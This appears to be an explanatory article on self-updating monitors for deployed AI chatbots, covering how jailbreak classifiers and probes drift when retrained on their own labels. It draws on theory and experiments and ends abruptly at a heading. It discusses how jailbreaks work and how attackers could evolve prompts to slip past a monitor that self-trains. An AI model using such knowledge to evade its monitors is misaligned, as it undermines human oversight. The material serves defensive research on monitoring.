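# Self-Updating Monitors for Deployed AI Systems and Drift Under Self-Training

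## What a self-updating monitor is and what can drift

A monitor is a detector that labels the inputs, outputs or internal states of a deployed AI system as harmful or harmless. A company that runs a chatbot may use one to block dangerous requests before the model answers them, or dangerous answers before anyone reads them. The industry calls a monitor that can block content a "guardrail". *LiSA* (2026), a proposal for adapting guardrails, describes existing ones as largely fixed during use. A self-updating monitor is one that its operators retrain or adjust during deployment, using the data it has been monitoring. They do this because users find new uses for chatbots and attackers find new ways round the defences, so a monitor that works well now may work badly next year.

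*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case. Users send prompts to a chatbot, and a separate classifier labels each prompt 1 for malicious or 0 for benign before it reaches the chatbot. The classifier is meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the chatbot's safety training. The jailbreaks in the paper combine an exploit, such as a long role-play in which the chatbot supposedly has no rules, with a payload, which is the harmful request itself. People share exploits because one exploit works with many payloads. The owner could retrain the chatbot to resist each new exploit, but retraining a large model is slow and expensive, whereas a small classifier can be updated every week.

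### Kinds of monitor

The monitor in that example is a text classifier, a language model that engineers have fine-tuned (trained further) to give a verdict on a piece of text. It is usually much smaller than the chatbot. It needs only the text from the chatbot, so it can run beside any model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that screening Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet.

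A probe avoids most of that computation by reusing work the chatbot has already done. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe only pools these into one vector h, for instance by averaging over the tokens, and computes σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Plain averaging does badly on long prompts, where many harmless sentences can outweigh a few dangerous ones, so Cunningham and colleagues also try scoring every token and taking the peak of a moving average. They also consider a middle option, which branches off from the chatbot near its end and retrains only the last layer or last few layers as a classifier.

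A general language model can also act as a judge. The operator puts the policy and the text to be judged in a prompt and asks for a verdict. This takes no training, and the operator can change the policy by editing the prompt. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use such a judge to apply a deployer's written policy, but only offline, because they think it is impractical to run one on every item of live traffic.

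Operators often screen exchanges with a monitor that uses little compute and pass only some of them to one that uses more. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe scores every exchange, those above a threshold go to a small text classifier, and the system averages the two scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design, called a cascade, to 2001 work on object detection in images. The second stage never checks what the first stage clears, so a harmful prompt that the first stage misses also produces no corrected label for updating the monitor.

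### The update cycle

An update has five steps: observe the traffic, label it, select what to train on, retrain, and deploy. In the basic version that Piet and colleagues describe, this takes a week. The service stores the week's prompts, and the current classifier labels them. All of them go into the training set, along with everything from earlier weeks. A new classifier trains on the enlarged set and screens the following week's prompts. People label only the first month of data.

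*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate cycle, which the security company Sangfor has run in production since April 2026. Its observing step includes a search for topics that are new to the guardrail. The system turns each conversation into a vector and measures its average distance from the ten nearest training examples. It keeps the conversations whose distance is greater than that of 99 per cent of the training examples, measured against each other in the same way, and groups them into clusters. Once a cluster has at least 30 members, a human team decides whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise.

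Most of the disagreement about self-updating monitors concerns the labelling step. The easiest labels to get are the monitor's own, known as self-labels (or pseudo-labels in the technical literature). Self-training means repeatedly labelling new data with the current detector and retraining on the result. Nobody checks the labels, and the retraining treats them as correct.

Another model can also supply labels. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), one detector screens the prompt and another screens the reply. When the first misses a jailbreak and the second catches it, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for the next update. The second detector has an advantage because the reply often reveals what a disguised prompt was asking for. Ming and colleagues instead use models to generate examples whose labels they know in advance. The generator rewrites a request that people have already marked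 as harmful, for example in classical Chinese, and the new text keeps the original label.

People are the remaining source, whether hired reviewers, the security staff who confirm a failure at Sangfor, or users who report one. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, distinguish methods that use unlabelled data from methods that ask an outside party for answers. Outside answers arrive late, if at all, and the traffic may have changed by then.

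Audit labels are labels from a source outside the update loop. The source can be a human or a model, such as a judge model that never trains on the monitor's verdicts. It is less clear whether *GuardrailAgent*'s output detector would qualify if the same loop were also updating it.

The next step is to select which examples to train on. Keeping everything is simple, but the training set grows without end. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, instead fills a fixed budget with 35 per cent toxic examples that the model is likely to miss, 25 per cent examples of abuse aimed at identity groups, 25 per cent harmless examples that it is likely to flag, and 15 per cent examples on which it is unsure. Ming and colleagues query the deployed guardrail eight times on each new example. They keep every example that it gets wrong even once or answers with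 low confidence, plus a portion of the easy ones. Both methods need labels from a source other than the monitor. Under pure self-training, the labels are the monitor's own predictions, so its mistakes can't be detected and selection can only pick out the examples on which it is unsure.

Some operators use gated updates, which must pass a test on data not used to make them before they are deployed. Sangfor's system scores a retrained guardrail by F1, a number out of 100 that falls when the guardrail misses harm or flags harmless text. The system deploys the new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The weekly cycle of Piet and colleagues does not gate its updates.

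### Counting the errors

A monitor can fail by letting harm through or by blocking something innocent. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 prompts in a week and 200 of them are harmful. (The figures are invented.)

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags, here 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent. The other 5 per cent is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 98 out of 9,800, or 1 per cent. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 2 per cent. Most monitors produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so an operator can raise the true positive rate by accepting more false alarms. Researchers therefore usually fix the false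 positive rate, often at 1 or 0.1 per cent, and compare true positive rates at that level.

If this monitor now trains on its own verdicts, 108 of its 10,000 training labels will be wrong, and most of the errors will be harmless prompts labeled "harmful". They make up 98 of the 288 prompts with that label, about a third, and that fraction grows as harmful prompts get rarer.

### What can drift

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines drift as a change over time in the joint probability P(X, y). For a monitor, X is the input it receives and y is the correct label. The joint probability equals P(X) × P(y|X), where P(X) is how often an input turns up and P(y|X) is how likely that input is to be harmful.

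The inputs alone may change. Users may start writing in another language, or an exploit with new wording may spread, while the correct label for any given prompt stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift or virtual drift. The class proportions P(y) can also change, as when a jailbreak goes viral and the harmful share of traffic jumps from 2 to 10 per cent. Statisticians call this prior probability shift or label shift.

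The right answer for a given input may also change, which is called concept shift or real concept drift. The obvious cause is a change in policy. Sandoval and Topcu consider a clause under which a chatbot breaks the rules by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing explicitly harmful. When a deployer adopts such a clause, the correct label for some exchanges changes from harmless to harmful, although their text stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a form of concept shift in which the distribution of the unlabelled data does not change. In that case, a monitor training on its own labels for unlabelled traffic would get no sign of the shift and would keep reproducing the old answers.

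These types overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose a crude monitor checks only for a certain phrase, which occurs in 10 per cent of harmful prompts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 2 per cent of all prompts are harmful, a prompt with the phrase is harmful with probability 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0098), or about 17 per cent. If 10 per cent are harmful, the probability rises to 53 per cent. The best guess for a prompt with the phrase changes from harmless to harmful, even though neither kind of user has changed how they write. Piet and colleagues assume that P(X) and P(y) change while P(y|X) stays fixed, so a prompt that was a jailbreak in March is still one in December. That seems reasonable for whole prompts and a stable definition of "jailbreak", but it would not cover a change of policy.

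Nor does the size of a shift say much about the danger. As Xin and colleagues point out, a small rise in abuse aimed at one group can matter a great deal while the overall statistics barely move, and large changes in the text may do no harm to accuracy. Operators nonetheless watch such statistics, because true labels are often missing once a system is running. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, describe shifts in the inputs and in the model's predictions as the usual stand-ins for accuracy. (Confusingly, they give the name "label drift" to a shift in predictions.)

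The changes described so far come from the traffic or the deployer. The monitored model can also change when its developer ships a new version. A monitor that uses the model's replies or activations then receives different inputs, even from the same users. Piet and colleagues exclude this kind of change by holding the chatbot fixed.

The monitor itself can also drift. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses the term criterion drift for changes that come from a learning algorithm's own choices rather than from the data, and notes that they affect learning in the same way as real concept drift. Self-training fits this description well. If this week's monitor starts labeling security questions as harmful, next week's monitor will train on data with those labels, just as if the policy had changed.

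### How deep an update goes

The most extensive update retrains all of a monitor's weights. Sangfor's system does this every round, starting from the original base model each time so that its operators can discard a bad round without its effects carrying over to the next. Full retraining can teach a monitor to detect features of the text that it previously ignored.

A shallower update freezes most of the network and trains a small part, which may be a classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal numbers into a verdict. Xin and colleagues train a head together with a set of small matrices that adjust the frozen weights. Sandoval and Topcu leave the safety classifier unchanged and add two probes on its internal states, each with a few thousand parameters. One probe estimates when a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. Updates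 like these take little compute and are easy to undo. But a probe or a head can only reweigh features that the frozen network already computes, so retraining it will not help if those features don't separate a new attack from ordinary text.

Moving only the decision threshold changes the monitor even less. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 catches more harmful prompts and flags more harmless ones, but it doesn't change how the monitor ranks prompts. If a new jailbreak scores below most ordinary traffic, any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag most of that traffic, which no business could accept. Even this adjustment needs labels, because holding the false positive rate at 0.1 per cent requires knowing which prompts are harmless.

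### The dispute

Piet and colleagues argue that self-training is enough if attacks change slowly and the first detector had enough human-labelled data to start from. Others worry about self-poisoning, in which a monitor that trains on its own mistakes may repeat them with more confidence each round and become less accurate. Some researchers would keep the self-labels but use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several detectors by vote, or boosting, which builds an ensemble in rounds and trains each new detector to focus on the cases earlier ones got wrong. Sandoval and Topcu take the stricter position that an update should go live only after passing a test against audit labels. Much of this disagreement is about how clean the labels are in practice and whether a failing monitor can detect its own failure. It is also about what happens when the monitored model and the monitor change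 at the same time, which is the least explored of these questions.

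## The case that self-training is enough when drift is slow

A monitor that was accurate last week is probably still accurate this week. If the traffic has changed only a little, the monitor labels almost all of it correctly, and a new monitor trained on those labels should be about as good as one trained on human labels. The new monitor will also have adapted slightly to the change, which prepares it to label the next week's traffic. Supporters of self-training rely on this argument. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works and when it fails.

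### A threshold that follows the traffic

Suppose a monitor scores each prompt and flags any that score above 0. Scores are spread evenly from −1.8 to −0.2 for harmless prompts and from 0.2 to 1.8 for harmful ones, so the monitor makes no mistakes. Then people start writing differently, and every score falls by 0.15. The lowest harmful score is now 0.05, still above the threshold, so the monitor labels everything correctly.

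The operator now retrains the monitor by setting the new threshold halfway between the highest score it labelled harmless (−0.35) and the lowest it labelled harmful (0.05), which is −0.15. The table applies this rule to three small shifts, and then to a single shift of the same total size.

| | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Threshold in use | Harmful prompts missed | Threshold after retraining |
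|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shift of 0.15 | −1.95 to −0.35 | 0.05 to 1.65 | 0 | none | −0.15 |
| Second shift of 0.15 | −2.10 to −0.50 | −0.10 to 1.50 | −0.15 | none | −0.30 |
| Third shift of 0.15 | −2.25 to −0.65 | −0.25 to 1.35 | −0.30 | none | −0.45 |
| One shift of 0.45 | −2.25 to −0.65 | −0.25 to 1.35 | 0 | 15.6% | 0 |

The traffic ends up in the same place either way. After the single large shift, though, harmful prompts with scores between −0.25 and 0 fall below the old threshold, so the monitor labels them harmless. They cover 0.25 of a range 1.6 wide, or 15.6 per cent of all harmful prompts. The highest score labelled harmless is now just under 0 and the lowest labelled harmful is just over it, so the halfway point is still 0, however often the operator retrains. The threshold ought to go in the clear gap between −0.65 and −0.25, but the rule uses only the scores on either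 side of the point where the labels change.

The monitor can recover from the jump if the operator uses a different rule and puts the threshold halfway between the average "harmless" score and the average "harmful" score. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the new threshold is about −0.30 and the monitor catches every harmful prompt again. How much drift counts as "slow" therefore depends on the training method as well as on the traffic. Even averaging would fail after a jump of 1.8, because no harmful prompt would score above 0, leaving no "harmful" labels to average.

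### What the theory guarantees

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved a general version of the first half of this example in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Their classifier, like a linear probe, compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Each prompt gets a penalty of 0 if it is on the correct side of the threshold by at least a margin γ, and 1 if it is on the wrong side. In between, the penalty rises linearly as the prompt gets closer to the threshold. The average penalty is called the ramp loss, written L below. A monitor with a low L makes few mistakes and puts few prompts close to the threshold.

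The theorem has three main conditions. In every period, some classifier of this kind must have a loss of at most a small number α*, although it can be a different classifier each time. The share of prompts that are harmful must stay the same. And it must be possible to turn last period's harmful prompts into this period's without moving any of them further than a distance ρ, and likewise for the harmless ones, with ρ smaller than γ. (Mathematicians call the smallest such distance the Wasserstein-infinity distance.) If the operator then retrains on n unlabelled prompts, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

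L(new) ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ/γ) × L(old) + α* + (4B/γ + √(2 log(2/δ))) / √n

L(old) is the old monitor's loss on the old traffic, and L(new) is the new monitor's loss on the new traffic. B limits how large the inputs are on average. The last term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows.

The factor in front of L(old) has two sources. Any prompt that the old monitor mislabels after the shift must have been on the wrong side of the threshold or within ρ of it before the shift, so its loss was already at least 1 − ρ/γ. The share of wrong self-labels is therefore at most L(old) / (1 − ρ/γ). The 2 comes from counting these wrong labels twice, because during training they can make a good classifier look worse by up to their share and a bad one look better by up to the same amount.

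The small steps in the example satisfy these conditions, with γ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.15. The factor is 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8, but the starting loss is 0, so the product is also 0. The jump of 0.45 is larger than the margin, so the theorem no longer applies. After that jump, a learner that minimises the ramp loss also fails to move its threshold from 0. Its loss there is 0.125 per harmful prompt, because of the prompts crowded around the threshold. Moving the threshold into the real gap would give a higher loss of 0.156, because it would contradict 15.6 per cent of the labels on harmful prompts.

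Real monitors start with some errors, and then the factor matters because it applies at every update. After T updates the bound becomes

L(T) ≤ β^(T+1) × (α₀ + (4B/γ + √(2 log(2T/δ))) / √n), where β = 2 / (1 − ρ/γ)

and α₀ is the starting loss. Even if each shift is tiny, β is at least 2. A monitor that starts with a loss of 0.001 and has unlimited traffic gets a bound of 2¹⁰ × 0.001, or just over 1, after nine updates. The loss can never be more than 1 anyway, so with weekly updates the guarantee is worthless after about two months.

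That is partly a worst case, but it isn't just the result of a loose bound. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of small shifts in which the loss doubles every two updates until it reaches one half, however much unlabelled data there is. More hopefully, they also prove that self-training on unlimited data can keep a classifier at the best possible accuracy indefinitely if each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud, the clouds move slowly and stay far enough apart, and the first classifier is close to the best possible one.

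Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication with addition:

ε(T) ≤ ε(0) + O(T∆ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

ε(0) is the first classifier's loss on the original data, and ε(T) is the loss after T updates. ∆ is the average distance between one period's data and the next, so T∆ is the total distance the data have moved. O and Õ hide constants, and Õ also hides logarithms. Each update adds one amount for the shift and another for sampling error, so ten updates add about ten times as much as one instead of multiplying the loss by a thousand. The analysis also makes looser assumptions, since it covers many loss functions and can measure distance by how far examples move on average, which makes a few outliers matter less.

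This is compatible with the example in which the loss keeps doubling, because the two analyses treat retraining differently. Kumar and colleagues train on yes-or-no labels and require a margin, so retraining can push a classifier away from a good position. They show that the loss can go from α to 2α even when the data do not change. In Wang and colleagues' equations, the new classifier fits the old one's outputs, which an exact copy of the old classifier already fits.

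For the same reason, the additive bound supports self-training less than it first appears to. The paper's first lemma limits how much any fixed classifier's loss can change when the data move a given distance. For a classifier that is never retrained, the lemma gives a bound of ε(0) plus a constant times the distance between the initial and final data, which is at most T∆. So the theorem rules out runaway errors in its setting, but it gives no reason to prefer self-training to doing nothing. The earlier margin result does give a reason, because in its setting a frozen classifier can end up wrong on every example while a self-trained one makes no errors.

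Wang and colleagues also found, on four datasets and averaging over 20 runs, that splitting the same overall shift into more steps first reduced the final error and then increased it. An operator choosing between weekly and monthly updates faces a similar tradeoff. Weekly updates keep each shift small, but they require about four times as many updates, each with a quarter of the data, so the T/√n term grows about eightfold. A follow-up, *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), develops the idea of constructing intermediate data along the shortest path from the old data to the new, but the operator of a monitor can't choose the path that live traffic takes.

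### Moving a little and arriving suddenly

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on images, including Portraits, a dataset of American high school yearbook photographs that the classifier sorts by gender. They trained the classifier on 2,000 labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on photographs from 1969 to 1973. The original classifier scored 75.3 per cent on the later photographs, and self-training directly on them raised its accuracy to 76.9 per cent. Self-training instead on the 14,000 unlabelled photographs in between, in order of date, raised it to 83.8 per cent. On handwritten digits that rotate gradually from upright to 60 degrees, the original classifier scored 31.9 per cent, direct self-training 33.0 per cent and gradual self-training 87.9 per cent.

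These gains depend on how the classifier is trained. Without regularisation (limits that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely), accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 83.8 to 45.8 per cent in a separate set of runs. It fell to 44.1 per cent when the labels were the classifier's probabilities instead of firm yes-or-no answers. In either case, the old classifier already fits its own labels perfectly, so training on them changes it little. Later methods do better on these benchmarks. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), which models drift as a continuous path, reports 97.0 per cent on rotated digits and 87.6 on Portraits, though its data splits may differ.

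In another experiment, which matters more for jailbreaks, Kumar and colleagues kept the upright digits and the steeply rotated ones but removed everything in between. Rotated digits made up 5 per cent of the first batch, and their share rose by five percentage points with each batch. The mixture hardly changed from one batch to the next, so by many statistical measures the drift was slow. Yet gradual self-training reached only 33.5 per cent accuracy, against 33.0 per cent for self-training directly on the final data. The rotated images were far from anything the classifier could already recognise, and raising their share slowly did not bring them any closer.

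A new jailbreak could easily arrive that way. Someone posts an exploit on a forum, and its share of traffic grows from nothing to a few per cent over some weeks. The share changes slowly, but the text of the exploit doesn't pass through intermediate versions that the monitor could learn from. Whether self-training can cope then depends on how much the new exploit resembles the old ones in the features the monitor uses, which theory alone can't tell us.

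### The test on jailbreaks

The best evidence on this point is the experiment by Piet and colleagues, which uses the basic weekly update cycle described earlier. Their dataset runs from February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, a much larger share of attacks than one would expect in a real service.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. There is no public record of which exploits people used on which day, so Piet and colleagues simulated usage from the votes. They collected 188 archived snapshots of the site, which gave them 76 reusable exploits, and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws, on average, represent novices, who pick an exploit with probability proportional to its net votes. The rest represent experienced users, who favour exploits whose votes are rising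 fastest. An exploit enters the pool only on the day its net votes peak, so new exploits arrive abruptly and then rise and fall in popularity. This pattern is closer to the failed digit experiment than to the successful one.

About 900 more come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites. The original labels were poor, so the team filtered and relabelled the prompts by hand. They gave almost every exploit in the dataset its own harmful request, to stop the detector from memorising a few common phrases. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations. To find jailbreaks among them, the team ran the prompts through a test model, read the 1,200 that produced toxic replies, and found 54.

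The detector is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Piet and colleagues compared the self-trained detector with one that never retrains after the human-labelled first month and with one that retrains every week on the correct labels for every prompt. Labelling every prompt would be far too expensive for a real service, but it shows the best that weekly retraining could achieve.

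| | True positive rate at 1% false positives | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on self-labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the detector that never retrains misses about 42 jailbreaks in every thousand, and the self-trained one misses about 3. A detector retrained with perfect human labels for every prompt did not do measurably better than the self-trained one. Across ten runs with different random seeds, the margin of error was 2 percentage points for the detector that never retrains and less than 0.1 for the other two, so retraining also made the results much more consistent. In the final month, the detector that never retrains caught only 94.5 per cent of jailbreaks at a 0.1 per cent false positive rate. The self-trained one still caught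 99.7 per cent, and it did just as well when it retrained once a month.

Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift. A detector that was never retrained gave each day's hardest jailbreak a score that fell only gradually over the months. They also describe the self-labels as virtually identical to the real ones, which would explain why the detectors trained on each were so similar.

The labels may have stayed so clean, even though whole exploits were arriving at once, because each exploit was repeated many times. The 76 exploits supply about 3,000 prompts, so each appears about 40 times on average, with different requests attached. Suppose the detector flags nine of the first ten copies of a new exploit. The next training set then contains nearly identical texts that are mostly labeled "harmful", and the retrained detector will probably flag them all. If it had flagged only one in ten,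 retraining would have led it to treat the exploit as harmless. If this explanation is right, self-training can correct the remaining errors on a new exploit only if the detector labels most copies correctly in the exploit's first week. This is a guess, because Piet and colleagues report overall rates and not results for each exploit.

The accumulated training set may also help. In both theoretical analyses, each new classifier trains only on the latest batch, so the original human labels persist only through their influence on the classifier. Here the human-labelled month stays in the training set permanently, although its share shrinks every week. That should help the detector keep recognizing ordinary jailbreaks.

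The figures at a 0.1 per cent false positive rate need some care, because that rate allows only about 20 false positives among the 19,650 harmless prompts, so a handful of unusual conversations could move the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of how to evaluate jailbreak detectors, warns that a threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts may give a different false positive rate on another. An operator who retrains every week without fresh human labels could not fully check that each new threshold gives the intended rate. This problem affects the comparison between self-labels and correct labels less, because both detectors are tested on the same prompts at the same false positive rate.

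### Where self-training fell short

Piet and colleagues also varied the set-up to find when the method stops working. The table gives true positive rates at a 1 per cent false positive rate. Unless otherwise noted, the detector starts with a month of human labels, retrains weekly and updates the whole model.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Correct labels | Self-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
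| One week of human labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week of human labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| One week of human labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | not tested | 97.8% |
| Only the most uncertain tenth of the data | 98.0% | not tested | 96.8% |
| Frozen model with a trained classification head | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
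| TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |

The amount of human-labelled data at the start makes a large difference. With one week of it instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, it caught 97.3 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5 per cent for a detector that never retrained and 99.8 per cent for one retrained on correct labels. The traffic and its drift were the same in both cases, but starting with less data produced a worse first detector, which made all the later labels worse.

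Retraining less often hurt only when the detector started with few initial labels. At 0.3 per cent false positives, a detector that began with one week of labels scored 97.3 per cent with weekly retraining and 95.6 with monthly retraining. With retraining every two months it scored 95.5, the same as with no retraining. When the detector began with a month of labels, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining in the final month of data. This fits the theory fairly well, since a good detector can absorb a larger shift before its labels start to go wrong, while a poor one can absorb very little.

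Training only on the examples the detector was least sure about lowered performance by 2 percentage points, even when half of the data was kept. This result is more surprising, because uncertain examples may well teach a detector the most when their labels are correct. But a detector's own labels are least reliable on these examples, so a training set made up only of them will contain a much higher share of errors. Piet and colleagues conclude that using all the data helps to prevent poisoning. Kumar and colleagues instead discard the 10 per cent of images their model is least confident about at each step, although they found similar results without this filter.

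The frozen model is perhaps the most useful case for anyone planning to use probes. With correct labels, the trained head scored 99.9 per cent, slightly higher than full retraining, so the frozen network already computed the features needed to recognise the new jailbreaks. With its own labels, the detector scored 95.6 per cent, below the 96.4 per cent it would have kept without retraining. TinyLlama gained about a point from its own labels, but correct labels would have given it more than six.

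These differences are uncertain because the team ran each variation only once. The detector without retraining had a margin of error of 2 points in the main experiment, so the gap between 97.5 and 98.0 could be chance, as could several of the other cases where self-training appears to do worse than no retraining. The gaps between self-labels and correct labels are larger, at 2 to 5 points, and retraining on correct labels hardly varied from run to run. It seems fairly safe to conclude that self-training lost most of its advantage in these set-ups, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

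### The conditions behind the result

The experiment holds fixed several things that may change in practice, including the chatbot and the right answer for each prompt. The dataset contains only single prompts written by people, with exploits that work for many different requests, so it leaves out multi-turn and automatically generated attacks.

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not know about the detector and do not design prompts to evade it. This may be the hardest assumption to defend. The exploits in the dataset had evolved to get past chatbots' safety training, and nobody was selecting them to evade this detector. If attackers could see which prompts it blocked, they would keep the ones that got through, and the detector would go on to label those "harmless". It would then tend to misclassify new exploits from the start, even if the traffic as a whole changed very slowly.

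The team claims only that common, reusable jailbreaks changed slowly enough during 2023 for a well-trained detector to keep up with them through self-training alone. They write that self-training fails against completely novel attacks, which they expect to appear over longer periods, so they pair the detector with a second one that examines how a model behaves when it receives a suspected exploit.

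### Evidence since then

No other team appears to have published a replication of that result on new data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites Piet and colleagues for the finding that detectors get worse as attacks change, but it does not test the self-training remedy. It addresses the related problem of noticing when a stream of attack prompts no longer comes from any known method. Its detector measures how unusual each prompt is for every known attack method and averages this over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if even the best-fitting method fits them poorly three times in a row.

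A tool like this could in principle help an operator detect when drift is no longer slow and self-training should pause, but so far it would be unreliable. This version detected 45.8 per cent of unseen attack methods, and an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8 per cent. The tool also starts from a stream of attack prompts, which an operator would first have to find among ordinary traffic.

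It is unclear whether jailbreaks still change as slowly as they did in 2023, but the limited evidence from industry suggests they don't. Ming and colleagues write that new variants now emerge daily, and that Sangfor's guardrail faced 15 new threat scenarios in two months of production, or roughly one every four days. Some of these were new kinds of harmful content rather than new exploits, so the count doesn't directly measure the drift that Piet and colleagues studied. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a weekly cycle that depends on each week being much like the last. Sangfor's system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work and without relying on the guardrail's own verdicts as labels.

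Drift is an older problem in malware detection, where *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes a compromise. People first label a small number of the most informative new samples, and the detector retrains on those. The partly updated detector then labels the rest and keeps only the labels it is confident about. The human labels come first because early mistakes could otherwise spread and grow from one update to the next. This compromise also fits the results for jailbreaks, where a detector's own labels worked well on the bulk of the traffic but badly when it trained only on the cases it was unsure about.

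## The case that a monitor's own labels corrupt it

When a monitor labels a jailbreak "harmless" and then trains on that label, the updated monitor becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. This is how self-poisoning starts, and the wider machine-learning literature usually calls it confirmation bias. *TIF* (2025), a paper on Android malware detectors, names it as the risk of using self-labels to reduce the need for human ones. Most of the evidence comes from malware detection and image recognition, where researchers have run self-training classifiers on long streams of data.

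### How one wrong label spreads

The linear probe described earlier gives a prompt the score p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the prompt's vector of activations. Training on one example typically changes the weights like this:

w ← w + η(y − p)h

Here y is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and η is the step size. The step also changes the scores of other prompts. For a prompt with vector h′, w·h′ changes by η(y − p)(h·h′), so the more closely a prompt resembles the training example, the more its score moves in the same direction as the example's.

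Suppose a probe flags anything above 0.5. A new exploit scores 0.45, so the probe misses it, while a variant of that exploit would score 0.55. Only the original turns up in the first week, and the probe trains on it with the label "harmless". In later weeks both turn up, and the probe trains on its verdicts for both. (The numbers are invented. Each vector has length 1, h·h′ is 0.8, η is 1 and b stays fixed.)

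| | Score of the exploit | Score of the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Before any retraining | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| After the first week | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| After the second week | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| After the third week | 0.14 | 0.21 |

A single wrong label pushes the variant's score below the threshold, although the probe would have caught the variant a week earlier. From then on, each prompt's wrong label also lowers the other's score. Over three weeks, the probe's confidence in its two verdicts rises from 55 per cent each to 86 and 79 per cent, while the number of correct verdicts falls from one to zero. A correct label in the first week would have raised the scores to 0.59 and 0.65, so the probe would have caught both prompts.

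A real training set also contains old jailbreaks with correct labels, and training on these raises the scores again. Whether an error grows or dies out depends on whether the wrong labels lower the scores more than the correct labels raise them, so the human labels that Piet and colleagues kept in their training set may have helped to contain such errors.

### Why confidence filters let errors through

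One precaution is to train only on labels that the monitor gives with high confidence, say 95 per cent or more. In the example above, this would have excluded the exploit in the first week. But the filter works only if the monitor is well calibrated, meaning that the labels it gives with 95 per cent confidence are right about 95 per cent of the time.

Neural networks often aren't well calibrated. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024), who developed the self-training method *MORPH* for malware detectors, plotted a network's confidence in its right and wrong verdicts on Windows and Android software. Confidence was generally higher for the right verdicts, but it was also high for some of the wrong ones. Drift makes this worse, because a network that is well calibrated on last year's malware can be badly calibrated on this year's.

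Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, measured how much filtering helps. In one test, a network sorted Windows programs into seven malware families and a harmless class, after the malware had changed. Of the labels with at least 95 per cent confidence, 31 per cent were wrong. Also removing samples that looked unusual for their predicted class lowered the error to 23 per cent. This was a hard case because the network had little data for some of the families, but on a larger collection of recent malware, about 12 per cent of the labels that passed both filters were still wrong, more than twice what the confidence threshold would suggest.

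A strict filter can also remove the examples most useful for retraining. New kinds of malware tend to get lower confidence than old ones, so the filter discards them, and the retrained detector learns mainly from samples it could already recognise. If the operator lowers the threshold, the filter keeps more samples of new malware but also more wrong labels.

The problem may take another form in stronger models. *CW-BASS v2*, a method for labelling the regions of an image, observes that modern pretrained networks give high confidence to almost everything. Filters that helped with older, less confident networks can then do harm. Monitors built on large language models might behave the same way, though this evidence comes only from images. The paper proposes estimating the error rate for each class on held-out data, which a monitor with only its own labels can't do.

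### DroidEvolver

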